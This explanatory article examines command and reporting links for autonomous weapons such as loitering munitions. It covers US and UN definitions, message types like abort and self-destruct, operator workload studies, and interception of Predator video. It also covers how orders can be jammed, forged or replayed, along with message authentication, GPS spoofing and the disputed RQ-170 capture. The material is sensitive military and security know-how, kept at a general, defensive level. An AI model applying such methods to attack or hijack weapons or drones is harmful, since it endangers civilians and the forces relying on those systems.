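# Command links for autonomous weapons: one-way and two-way communication, and who may order a strike or self-destruction

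## What a command link carries and the ways it can be arranged

A command link carries messages between a weapon and the people responsible for it after launch. It matters most for weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves, because it may be the only way to change what they do after launch. Engineers can omit the link, make it one-way, or make it two-way. The command channel carries orders to the weapon, and the reporting channel carries back status, images and target data. The agent is the software on board that chooses the weapon's actions based on what it senses and what operators have told it.

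A loitering munition is a small winged weapon that circles above an area until it finds something to attack and then dives into it. Suppose its operators launch one to look for a rocket launcher, then learn that the launcher has driven into a town or that a ceasefire has begun. If the munition has no link, they can only wait for it to find something that fits its instructions or run out of fuel. A command channel alone would let them call it off, but they would not know whether the order had got through. A reporting channel alone would let them watch the attack but not stop it. With both, they could call the munition off and see it turn away. But every radio on board adds cost and weight and gives an enemy something to detect, block or imitate, so having both channels is not necessarily best.

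### The engagement sequence

An engagement is a chain of steps that leads to an attack. The military calls this a "detect-to-engage sequence" or "kill chain", according to Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). For the loitering munition, the chain has five steps: search, identify, select, engage and assess.

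During the search, the munition flies to its assigned area and scans it. Operators with a command channel can move the search area, shorten the search or end it. A reporting channel can carry the munition's position, its remaining fuel and its camera images.

To identify an object, the software compares sensor readings with a stored library of target signatures. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that such software was rather crude as of 2017. It recognised tanks by shape and height and submarines by sound, and it made more false detections in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Better image recognition has since become available, but the link can still be used at the same step. The munition can send a picture of the possible target, and a person can reply that it is, for example, a bus.

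During selection, when a candidate becomes a target, an operator can name the target, or approve or refuse the agent's proposal. During the engagement, which is the dive, the only useful incoming message is an order to break off. The last stage is assessment. An expendable munition destroys its own camera on impact, so it must send any report on the result before the warhead goes off, and a second sensor must supply the rest.

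### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The US military classifies a weapon by whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank potential targets, time its own shot and home in by itself, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

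An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon. It selects and engages targets on its own, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". To meet this definition, a stop command must take effect before that damage occurs.

The distinction between these categories depends largely on the phrase "specific target group." The department uses it to mean a discrete set of objects, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks or one flotilla, and expressly excludes a general class or type, such as every tank of a given model. The reason for the exclusion is that practically all such weapons search for types that somebody loaded into a library beforehand. If choosing a type counted as choosing a target, nearly every autonomous weapon would qualify as semi-autonomous, since a person always picks the library. An operator who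 selects a formation has decided to attack those particular vehicles in that place, whereas one who selects a tank model has supplied only a description, and the weapon determines which objects match it.

This distinction leads to some odd classifications. The CBU-105 is a bomb dispenser that glides over a column of vehicles and releases 40 small submunitions, each of which finds and attacks a vehicle by itself. Work counts it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the column, although he concedes that some readers of the policy disagree. The CAPTOR, a moored sea mine that listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them, effectively chose its own targets, but it falls outside the directive because the directive does not cover mines.

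None of the definitions mentions a radio, so a heat-seeking missile that nobody can contact after launch is still semi-autonomous if the pilot chose its target. The Patriot air defence system is autonomous in its automatic mode, even when a crew is at the console ready to override it.

On 4 September 2026 a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed by consensus on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which the lawyer Aurel Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the description depends on capability, a weapon that can do all this alone is still covered if a command link is added. Sari also points out that in a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, one machine may spot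 a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and the roles may change from one engagement to the next. A command channel can therefore carry messages from another machine that no person has written or read. There is still little agreement on the terms, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the American definitions need an update.

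### Four arrangements

The Israeli Harpy, which attacks radar installations, has no command link after launch. It flies to a preset area, searches for radar emissions and dives on a source that fits its instructions. SIPRI describes it as operating in complete autonomy, and lists a mode with a human operator only for its successors. Such a weapon needs no signal that an enemy could jam, but its operators must get everything right before launch, which is the last human decision about the attack.

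The American military nearly fielded a similar weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which could fly about 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of missile launchers. According to Work, Pentagon leaders feared that it would hit the wrong targets, and they worried more as the search area and search time increased. A data link could have solved the problem, he writes, but it would have cost more and added vulnerabilities. He explains the leaders' worry by citing the directive's rule that a weapon must stop or request further input if it cannot finish within its operators' limits. But that rule dates from 2012, and according to SIPRI the LOCAAS programme ended in 2007, so the rule cannot be why it ended. SIPRI's explanation is that the Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

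An orders-only link carries commands to the weapon but no data back from it. Judging by public descriptions, early versions of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, had this kind of link. According to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation procurement command, the missile steers by inertial guidance in a long-range shot while the launching aircraft sends it updated target information. Once it is close enough, the missile switches on its own radar and guides itself to the target without the aircraft's help.

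Besides improving accuracy, these updates help keep the missile on the operator's chosen target, even though nobody supervises the final attack. The directive treats a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous on the understanding that crews will use it so that, as far as possible, only the chosen target is in view when its seeker turns on. If the target has moved and no update arrives, the seeker may detect a different aircraft instead. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2004) described plans to give a later version a two-way link, which would let fighters add the missile's radar data to their own displays.

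Links that only send reports back from the weapon are less familiar. The AGM-88E, an American missile that hunts air defence radars, carries a Weapon Impact Assessment transmitter. *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes the transmitter as sending a hit assessment in real time over a national broadcast system, and lists no receiver for orders in flight. The Department of Defense's *AGM-88E AARGM SAR*, an acquisition report, adds that the data go to satellites in the last moments of flight. Commanders can use the data to decide whether to fire again, but not to change the shot already under way.

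The Tomahawk Block IV cruise missile, in service since 2004, has both channels. Operators can redirect it by satellite to any of 15 alternate targets stored before launch, or to any GPS coordinates, according to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025). It can circle while they decide, and its camera can show them damage on the ground. DVIDS's *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, a Navy announcement, also mentions messages about the missile's health and accuracy. The Tomahawk has the fullest link of these four examples, but it is one of the less autonomous weapons because people choose its targets.

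The same weapon can also use different arrangements on different missions. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, can attack radars autonomously or work under an operator who watches through its sensors. When Azerbaijan used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, its forces reportedly chose the supervised mode.

### When a link gives control

A link makes a weapon less autonomous only if someone can use it in time. The picture must reach the operator, the operator must understand it and act, the order must travel back, and the weapon must respond, all before impact.

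Suppose a munition begins its dive twelve seconds before impact. The picture takes two seconds to reach the operator, who needs six to notice a civilian car and press the abort button. The order takes two seconds to reach the munition, which needs one more to pull out. The total is eleven seconds, so the car is spared with one second left. If network congestion delays the picture by another two seconds, the total is thirteen and the car is destroyed, even though the radio is the same and the operator is just as attentive.

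Some weapons leave no room for live supervision. The CBU-105's submunitions attack within seconds of release, and Work calculates that supervising each one would take 40 operators. He concludes that a blanket rule requiring live supervision and a deactivation switch would be unrealistic, and might push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more harm. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes a related argument, drawing on experience in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. He points out that the policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but not a "human in the loop". When too many missiles are coming in and a crew switches the Phalanx, a ship's last-ditch defensive gun, to automatic, the crew exercises that judgment by deciding to make the switch.

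The opposing view is that control is meaningful only if a person can intervene at every step. The submunitions are a good counterexample to the strictest form of this view, but a poor guide to loitering munitions. SIPRI gives the Harpy NG, a later Harpy, a loitering time of nine hours, during which much can happen that no commander foresaw at launch. A working link matters more as the gap between the last human decision and the attack grows, and this was the Pentagon's difficulty with LOCAAS.

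### The messages

The messages that pass over these links fall into seven types.

Target assignment tells the weapon what to attack or where to look. Redirecting a Tomahawk to new coordinates is an example.

A permission or hold order changes the weapon's permission state, the set of actions its software may take at that moment without new human input. The Super aEgis II, a fixed South Korean sentry gun, is an example of a weapon with different permission states. Its maker first designed it to run the whole sequence, including firing, without an operator, then added safeguards when prospective buyers worried about mistakes. In its most restrictive mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command to shoot.

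An abort breaks off an engagement but lets the mission continue. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, calls its version "wave-off", and Seapower reported in 2020 that operators could use it if they saw non-combatants too close to the target. The current model still has wave-off and can also recommit to an attack, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2026). Operators of the supervised loitering weapons in SIPRI's survey could abort until a few seconds before impact.

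A recall ends the mission and orders the weapon to return or stand down. It works only if the weapon can land or otherwise survive, which most of the loitering munitions SIPRI examined could not do. A disarm order leaves the weapon intact but prevents its warhead or gun from firing. A self-destruct mechanism built into the weapon destroys it. An operator, a timer or a condition the weapon senses can trigger this mechanism, so even a weapon without a link can have one.

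The last type, the status report, travels the other way. It can be as small as a confirmation that the weapon is working or as large as live video.

Which of these can pass after launch depends on the channels the designers fitted, and on whether the weapon can physically carry out the order:

| Message | No link after launch | Orders only | Reports only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target assignment | Before launch only | Yes, receipt unconfirmed | Before launch only | Yes |
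| Permission or hold | Preset conditions only | Yes, receipt unconfirmed | Preset conditions only | Yes |
| Abort | No operator order; preset rules only | Yes, receipt unconfirmed | No operator order; preset rules only | Yes, if it arrives in time |
| Recall | Preset return only | Yes, receipt unconfirmed | Preset return only | Yes |
| Disarm | Preset condition only | Yes, receipt unconfirmed | Preset condition only | Yes |
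| Self-destruct | Timer or sensed condition only | Yes, receipt unconfirmed | Timer or sensed condition only | Yes |
| Status report | No | No | Yes | Yes |

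## Reports from the weapon to its operators

A status report can change an attack only if somebody acts on it in time, but operators have uses for late reports too.

### What operators learn

The most direct use of a report is to confirm a target. An operator who sees a loitering munition's picture of a supposed rocket launcher can look for things the software has no category for, such as children beside the vehicle. Even if the operator can't send commands to that munition, they can hold back the next one.

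Reports also reveal malfunctions. In *Post-Westgate SWAT* (2013), Nyagudi, a security analyst in Nairobi, writes that commanders need a weapon to report its navigation and targeting data, how fast it is using up its supplies, any malfunctions and its sensor readings. He warns that a weapon usually cannot detect threats inside itself, so a message that all systems are normal covers only the faults the weapon was designed to sense. He proposes fitting several autopilot modules of different designs and discarding any reading that disagrees with the rest, though this fails if one false satellite signal misleads them all. Operators can catch some of these errors by comparing parts of a report. If a weapon reports a position over a river while its camera shows a car park, its navigation has failed, even if its self-test found nothing.

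Commanders can often identify a miss from the last picture the weapon sends before impact. But a false report of a hit can be worse than no report, because aircraft may then fly towards a radar that still works.

Investigators need a record of what the weapon sensed, how its software interpreted the readings, and which orders it had at the time. A reusable aircraft can return with this record, but if the weapon is an expendable munition, only the data it transmitted survives.

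### From sensor to screen

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second, each 1,280 by 720 pixels with 24 bits per pixel, produces about 664 megabits of data a second. Nyagudi gives 8.1 megabits a second as the capacity of a data link on the American Advanced Extremely High Frequency military satellites. At that rate, a single uncompressed picture would take 2.7 seconds to send. To send the video as it is recorded, the munition must compress it about 80-fold, even with the whole link to itself. Compression software mainly sends the changes between successive pictures and discards fine detail.

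The camera loses some detail before the picture is sent. If the picture covers a strip of ground 640 metres wide, each pixel covers half a metre. A car is then about nine pixels long, and a person seen from above fills roughly one. If the software halves the resolution to save link capacity, the car shrinks to four or five pixels and the person may disappear.

Sending the report by satellite adds delay. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, is about 35,800 kilometres up, so a signal travelling at the speed of light takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and back down. An order sent in reply takes another 0.24 seconds. A satellite 550 kilometres up would add less than four thousandths of a second each way if it were in view of both the munition and the ground station.

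The distance to a geostationary satellite therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the two-second delay in the earlier diving-munition example. Compression, encryption, decoding, relays and waiting for a turn on a shared link can account for the rest. In one of Nyagudi's designs, a small robot searching a building sends its findings through a second robot to a larger vehicle, which passes them to the command centre through satellites or a ground repeater. Each stage adds delay and another place where the message can get lost. A car moving at 15 metres a second travels 30 metres during a two-second delay, so the operator sees it that far behind its actual position.

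Nyagudi suggests saving link capacity by sending black-and-white video, or diagrams instead of video. Sending less data also saves power. But a diagram shows only what the agent has concluded. For example, a launcher symbol on a map doesn't include the evidence for identifying the object as a launcher.

### Detection and interception

Any weapon that transmits can give away its position. A receiver with a directional antenna can find the bearing of a signal, and bearings from two places show roughly where the transmitter is. Encryption hides the content of a report but not the radio signal itself. A narrow beam pointed at a satellite, or a burst lasting a fraction of a second, is harder to detect than an hour of video broadcast in all directions. The ground station can receive reports without transmitting, so receiving them doesn't expose its position in this way.

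In the best-known interception of such reports, militants in Iraq regularly captured live video from American Predator drones with software costing as little as $25.95, as *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) disclosed in the Wall Street Journal. The program, SkyGrabber, was sold for intercepting files other people were downloading by satellite. US forces first found drone footage in December 2008, on a captured Shiite militant's laptop, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. They found more the following July. There was no evidence that the militants could control the drones, but AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) noted that the security flaw made it possible to monitor and track the aircraft.

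The US government had known since the 1990s that the video feed was unencrypted and assumed that its adversaries could not exploit it. The command channel was encrypted, and Schneier on Security's *Intercepting Predator Video* attributes the difference to the work of managing keys. Crews flew the drones from desks at American bases, where a few people could look after the keys. The video went to soldiers of several nationalities, with different security clearances, on many kinds of field terminal, and each terminal would have needed a current key. *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009) suggests that cost and the difficulty of encrypting video when engineers designed the Predator were also reasons.

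Bruce Schneier, the security expert who wrote the first of these essays, thought that leaving the video unencrypted was almost certainly the right decision. He argued that a soldier whose key failed would lose the picture when he needed it, while an insurgent who came across a stream would have little idea what it showed. His second point looks weak, because militants were regularly recording the video and, as Chris Wysopal noted in a comment on the essay, the stream also carried altitude, latitude and longitude. Another reader, Nicholas Weaver, proposed copying satellite television, in which every receiver has its own key and the broadcaster cuts off any receiver that goes missing. A third objected that the broadcaster must then know who all the receivers are, and that forces in a hastily assembled coalition often don't know this.

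The repair took years. On 17 December 2009 a defence official told reporters that the problem had been "taken care of". But in 2012 *Majority of US drones still openly broadcasting secret video*, citing Wired, reported that more than half of the Predators and Reapers still sent unencrypted video, and gave 2014 as the expected end of the refit. An open feed from an autonomous weapon could do more damage, because an enemy with enough recordings could work out what the weapon attacks and what it ignores, and disguise vehicles accordingly.

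### How many weapons one person can watch

Even a secure report is useless until an operator reads it. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) applies the mathematics of queues to teams of pilots who share a larger number of aircraft and must keep switching between them. The simplest such model has one operator, and both the arrival times and the handling times of reports are random. If an average of λ reports arrive each minute and the operator can handle μ, the average wait before the operator opens a report is λ / (μ(μ − λ)) minutes.

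If the operator takes an average of 20 seconds to handle a report, μ is 3 per minute. If five weapons each send a report every four minutes, the average wait is 14 seconds, which is longer than the munition's twelve-second dive. With ten weapons, the average wait rises to 100 seconds. With twelve, reports arrive as fast as the operator can handle them, and the backlog grows without limit.

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six expert drone pilots to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature model of the city. Three times in each seven-minute session, they froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what the drones were doing and what would happen next. The average score for awareness of the drones' status and safety was 0.86 out of 1 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with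 fifteen. Workload on a ten-point scale rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3. With fifteen drones, the pilots mostly stopped planning and responded to alerts instead. One pilot called five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

Parcel delivery seems to allow far larger fleets. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) fitted six pilots from the delivery company Wing with body sensors and eye trackers while they supervised simulated flights around Dallas for an hour at a time. The pilots supervised about 30 airborne drones in their first session and an average of 76 in their second. Their workload did not differ significantly between sessions and generally stayed in the normal range, although a computer model had predicted overload in both. Some pilots were slow to notice a change in the weather that required them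 to pause operations. Six pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect of fleet size, and practice may have hidden one because everyone supervised the larger fleet second. In *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations*, Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the number of drones had a small effect on workload and that other visual and mental demands mattered more.

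Each of Wing's drones rarely needs a person because it handles most surprises itself, but supervision becomes harder when several problems arise at once. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a 2025 study in which certified pilots successfully supervised four simulated firefighting aircraft while answering radio instructions. They did worse when other aircraft intruded, especially when two came at once from distant places. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones and asked for the colour of one that had vanished. Adding two drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight reduced it. Operators might face a similar jump when jamming ends and a dozen weapons start reporting again.

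How the information reaches the operator also matters. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people watch for hazards approaching a single simulated vehicle. The participants reported lower awareness and a higher workload with a drone than with a car, partly because hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, compared with 8 positions on the ground for the car. A vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard improved their awareness without adding to their workload.

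*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, reports that in field studies in an American military research programme, one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) repeats a claim on Chinese state television that a single soldier can control more than 200 drones. One person may well be able to give a swarm of that size a common objective, but checking a proposed target from each drone is much harder. At 20 seconds a target, one round of checks for 200 drones would take 67 minutes. Nobody in the experiments above had to decide whether an object was a lawful target, so even the lower numbers in those experiments may be too high for weapons.

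### Monitoring and radio silence

Nyagudi released his monograph weeks after gunmen attacked the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi in September 2013. He favours using autonomous weapons in such sieges, but argues that it "would not be tenable" for a force to field them haphazardly if it cannot monitor, track or coordinate them. He reasons that the weapons exist to serve an organisation and the society behind it, and that a command centre cannot judge whether they are doing so if it receives nothing from them.

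He also argues that every weapon will meet problems its software cannot solve. A program is a finite string of bits, so all programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many decision problems to number this way. He concludes that the weapon should send its hardest problems to powerful computers elsewhere. The mathematics is sound but does not support this conclusion, because those computers also run programs and face the same limit. They can offer more speed and data, which is a good enough reason for a link.

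To keep hackers out, Nyagudi wants reports to flow only from the weapon to the command centre, encrypted with single-use keys. This conflicts with his plan to send problems elsewhere to be solved, since the weapon would have to receive the answers. It also leaves no way to send the weapon a stop order, although he discussed such orders in a separate 2014 protocol.

The military argument for silence is that a weapon which reports may not survive to reach its target. Some weapons must stay silent because seawater blocks most radio signals, and a submerged vehicle cannot send video to a satellite. Silent operation is also technically possible. *GURU* cites trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of a system in which one commander supervises several cooperating aircraft, some of them conducted with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Engineers at a Chinese state company claim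 that their swarm of 96 drones can finish its mission together "even with zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). But without a link, a swarm could also carry out its mission wrongly without anyone finding out.

If Nyagudi's argument required constant monitoring, it would rule out the Harpy and every submerged weapon. A more workable version would require reports at planned moments. A munition could cross the front line in silence, send a short burst on reaching its search area, and send another when it selects a target. The AGM-88E already transmits only in its last moments of flight, when giving away its position matters very little. With a schedule, operators could also infer from a missed report that something may be wrong. They could do little with that knowledge if the weapon were a missile flying for two minutes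 towards a known radar. But Nyagudi's argument is much stronger than the case for complete silence when a munition circles for nine hours above roads that civilians use.

### When the agent is wrong about its target

A report is less useful if it only repeats the agent's mistake. Suppose a search area contains one rocket launcher and 99 lorries. The agent recognises a real launcher 90 per cent of the time and mistakes a lorry for one 5 per cent of the time. In an average search, it reports 0.9 real launchers and about 5 lorries as launchers, so only about 15 per cent of its target reports are correct. An operator who receives only the word "launcher" and a map position cannot tell which reports are correct.

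If a picture lets the operator reject nine in ten of the lorries and accept 95 per cent of the real launchers, 63 per cent of the approved targets will be launchers. This is a large improvement, but more than a third of the approved attacks would still hit lorries. The calculation also assumes that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. At half a metre per pixel, a lorry that the software classifies as a launcher may look like one to the operator too.

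An agent can help its operators by reporting its uncertainty. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments for the US Army in which an agent showed operators its plan, its reasoning, and the outcomes it predicted with their likelihood. In three military tasks, this information helped operators judge when to follow the agent's advice. Even an imperfect agent was useful if it showed its limits. However, each trial was a separate, static decision, and the method depends on the agent reporting low confidence when it is wrong. If it identifies a lorry as a launcher with 97 per cent confidence, displaying that number makes the operator more likely to approve the attack.

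Evidence that the agent has not classified, such as a camera view, is a better safeguard. To simulate a loss of GPS, Xu and colleagues made the drones' positions on the display inaccurate. The pilots used the display for rough positioning and relied on the camera view for precision. However, they had an alert, and an agent that has misidentified a target will usually raise none. Nyagudi's small robots could provide a second view by photographing a suspected target from inside a building before the larger vehicle attacks. Investigators can also check stored pictures against the agent's log and find, for example, that it recorded a lorry as a launcher.

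## Orders to the weapon and how they are forged, blocked and protected

If the agent reports a launcher but the operator sees a lorry, the operator can save the lorry only by getting an order to the munition in time. An enemy can attack the command channel by blocking orders, forging them, replaying old ones, or taking over the station or person that sends genuine ones. False navigation signals can also send the weapon to the wrong place without changing its orders.

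### Blocking, forgery, replay and takeover

The usual way to block an order is jamming, which means transmitting radio noise that drowns out the signal. Whether the order gets through depends on how strong each signal is when it arrives, and strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operators' transmitter is 50 kilometres from the munition and an equally powerful jammer is 5 kilometres away, the noise arrives 100 times stronger than the order. Engineers respond with antennas that receive mainly from one direction, signals that spread over many frequencies, and relays that shorten the distance. A jammer near the target may be too far from the ground station to disturb reception there, so reports can still come back after orders have stopped getting through, and operators may watch an attack that they can't stop.

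A forged order is one the enemy writes. If a weapon accepts any message in the right format, an enemy who has worked out the format can give it a new target or call off every attack. In a letter to the Pentagon, US senator Gallego (2026) points out that an enemy also has a reason to make an American weapon kill civilians in an allied country, because that country might then restrict American use of its bases and airspace.

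A replayed order is genuine but out of date. On Monday, an enemy might record the signal that permits a munition to attack, then transmit it again on Tuesday, after a ceasefire. They don't need to decrypt the recording if they can tell from the weapon's behaviour what the order did.

An enemy who takes over the sender needs none of these methods. An intruder in the control station's computers can issue technically valid orders, and so can an officer who has been threatened or bribed. In October 2011, news reports described a keystroke-logging virus at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, an American drone command centre. Recording keystrokes falls far short of controlling an aircraft, but encrypting the radio link does not keep such a virus out.

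### Authentication

Authentication protects against forgery. In a common method, the control station and the weapon hold the same secret key, which is a long random number. The station's computer puts the order and the key through a mathematical function to produce a short string of bits, called a tag, and sends the tag with the order. The weapon repeats the calculation on the order it received and compares the result with the tag. If someone has altered the order or made up a tag without the key, the two will almost certainly differ, and the weapon will discard the message.

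Encryption alone doesn't stop an enemy from altering an order. With some common ciphers, changing one bit of the encrypted message changes the same bit of the decrypted order. If that bit distinguishes "hold" from "fire", an enemy who knows its position can reverse the order without being able to read it.

An enemy without the key can still guess. A tag of k bits has 2^k possible values, and only one of them is right for a given order. A blind guess therefore succeeds with probability 1 / 2^k, and the probability that at least one of N guesses succeeds is at most about

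N / 2^k

A 32-bit tag has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. An enemy who makes 1,000 attempts has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of success.

N can be large. A munition that checks ten messages a second during a nine-hour flight could receive 324,000 guesses, which raises the probability to about 1 in 13,000. If the enemy does this to 1,000 munitions, the probability that at least one accepts a forged order is as high as 7.5 per cent. A 64-bit tag reduces this to about 2 in 100 billion. The extra 32 bits take about three thousandths of a second to send on a link that carries 10,000 bits a second, so there is little reason to use a shorter tag. The weapon could instead stop accepting messages after several bad tags, but an enemy could then send bad tags deliberately to lock out the real operators.

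The formula assumes that the enemy doesn't have the key, but this method requires a key in every weapon, and some weapons crash without exploding. If a whole batch shares a key, anyone who extracts it from a dud can command the rest. If each weapon has its own key, an extracted key works only on the weapon it came from, but operators must then manage thousands of keys. Similar work was one reason the Predator's video stayed unencrypted. Another solution is to use digital signatures. The station signs each order with a private key that never leaves the station, and the weapon holds only a public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

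### Freshness

A replayed order passes these checks because the enemy has copied its valid tag or signature too, so the weapon must also check that the order is new. The station can number its orders and include the number when it calculates the tag. The weapon then rejects any order whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. It must keep that last number through a power cut, or it will accept old orders again.

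Numbering orders doesn't protect against delayed ones. If an enemy records an order while preventing the weapon from receiving it, the number is still unused, and the weapon will accept the recording later unless a newer order has arrived first. An expiry time solves this problem because the weapon will reject a permission to attack after, for example, 60 seconds. But the weapon then needs a reliable clock, and many devices set theirs by navigation satellites, whose signals an enemy may be able to imitate. A weapon with a reporting channel can do without a clock by sending a random number and accepting only an order that includes it.

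Even perfect authentication checks don't help against jamming, because a weapon can't verify an order it never receives. They also accept orders from anyone who has stolen the key, and they can't detect bad intent in a genuine sender, although requiring several people to approve an order makes it harder for one of them to misuse the weapon.

### False navigation signals

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If someone transmits convincing imitations of these signals, the receiver calculates a false position, and the autopilot steers to correct an error that doesn't exist. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in July 2012 that military GPS signals use encryption to prevent counterfeiting, but civilian ones are like Monopoly money, with a detailed structure but no protection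 against forgery.

His team had demonstrated this a month earlier at White Sands, New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone of a type that police forces use, and its operator had ordered it to hover 50 feet above the ground. From a hilltop about half a mile away, the team transmitted false signals that made the drone's receiver calculate that it was rising. The autopilot made the drone descend, and a safety pilot had to take over about 10 feet above the ground. The receiver's standard check discarded any signal that disagreed with the others, but the false signals all agreed. The team never sent the drone an order, and the autopilot descended because it was still set to hover at 50 feet.

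University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) describes the test as the first unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone by GPS spoofing. In a statement for the same hearing, AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, objected that the team had chosen an easy target, a drone hovering close to the ground with minimal safeguards. The team had needed four years to develop its software, and a real attacker would also have to track a moving aircraft. Humphreys agreed that building a spoofing transmitter was beyond the average hacker, though he thought new radio equipment was bringing it within reach of more people. AUVSI's objection is reasonable for criminals in 2012 but weaker for a state at war, which has radars to track aircraft and can spend years preparing.

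Drones can check GPS against other sensors. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, but their small errors accumulate, and most navigation systems use GPS to correct them. A false position that drifts slowly enough can therefore look like an ordinary sensor error. Humphreys estimated that an enemy could introduce only about a fifth as much false acceleration unnoticed in a larger aircraft with better inertial sensors as in a small drone. He recommended the approach used in Google's self-driving car, which constantly compared GPS with its lidar, radar and cameras.

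Position matters more for an autonomous weapon because it may determine what the weapon is allowed to attack. Suppose a munition has permission to attack rocket launchers within an uninhabited square 10 kilometres across. If false signals shift its calculated position 8 kilometres to one side, four-fifths of the area it searches will lie outside the square, even though all its orders are genuine and it is following them.

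### The loss of the RQ-170

In early December 2011 an American RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone, came down in Iran. US officials said it was flying for the CIA (Martinez, 2011, *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*). Iranian television showed the drone apparently almost intact, and President Obama asked Iran to return it. How Iran got the drone is still disputed.

The Iranian government said that its cyberwarfare unit had taken over the drone in flight. An unnamed engineer gave the most detailed account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. He said they had not needed to break the command channel's protection.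 According to him, the drone's underside was damaged because the altitudes of the two places differed by a few metres.

US officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous". Schneier (2011), in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, thought that a malfunction didn't make much sense because, judging from the pictures, the drone had neither crashed nor been shot down, and its fail-safe mechanisms should have brought it home. But he also wrote that taking control of it in the air would have required a serious failure of security design.

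The engineer's account would solve this puzzle, because the fail-safe would have worked as intended but taken the drone "home" to the wrong place. But the account comes from one anonymous man working for Iran, and there are technical reasons to doubt it. According to AUVSI, the Pentagon had required protection against false GPS signals on newly acquired drones since October 2006, although it isn't publicly known what protection this drone had. Some aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation. Some US officials said that the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display, in which case there was no soft landing to explain. The University of Texas at Austin rightly said six months later that the case had underscored the fear of GPS deception but had "not proven" it.

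### Drones linked by optical fibre

In Ukraine, both sides have responded to jamming by replacing the radio on many drones with a thin optical fibre that unreels behind the drone as it flies. Pulses of light carry orders to the drone and video back. There is no radio link for an enemy to jam or locate, and an outsider would have to reach the fibre or one of its ends to insert a false order. Orders also arrive quickly, because light travels through 100 kilometres of fibre in about 0.5 milliseconds, compared with about 250 milliseconds for a signal relayed by a geostationary satellite.

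Fibre-linked drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces. On the Russian side, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, warned on 19 November that Russian forces had stepped up their use of fibre-linked Molniya drones in several front-line areas, and that these drones were hard to detect.

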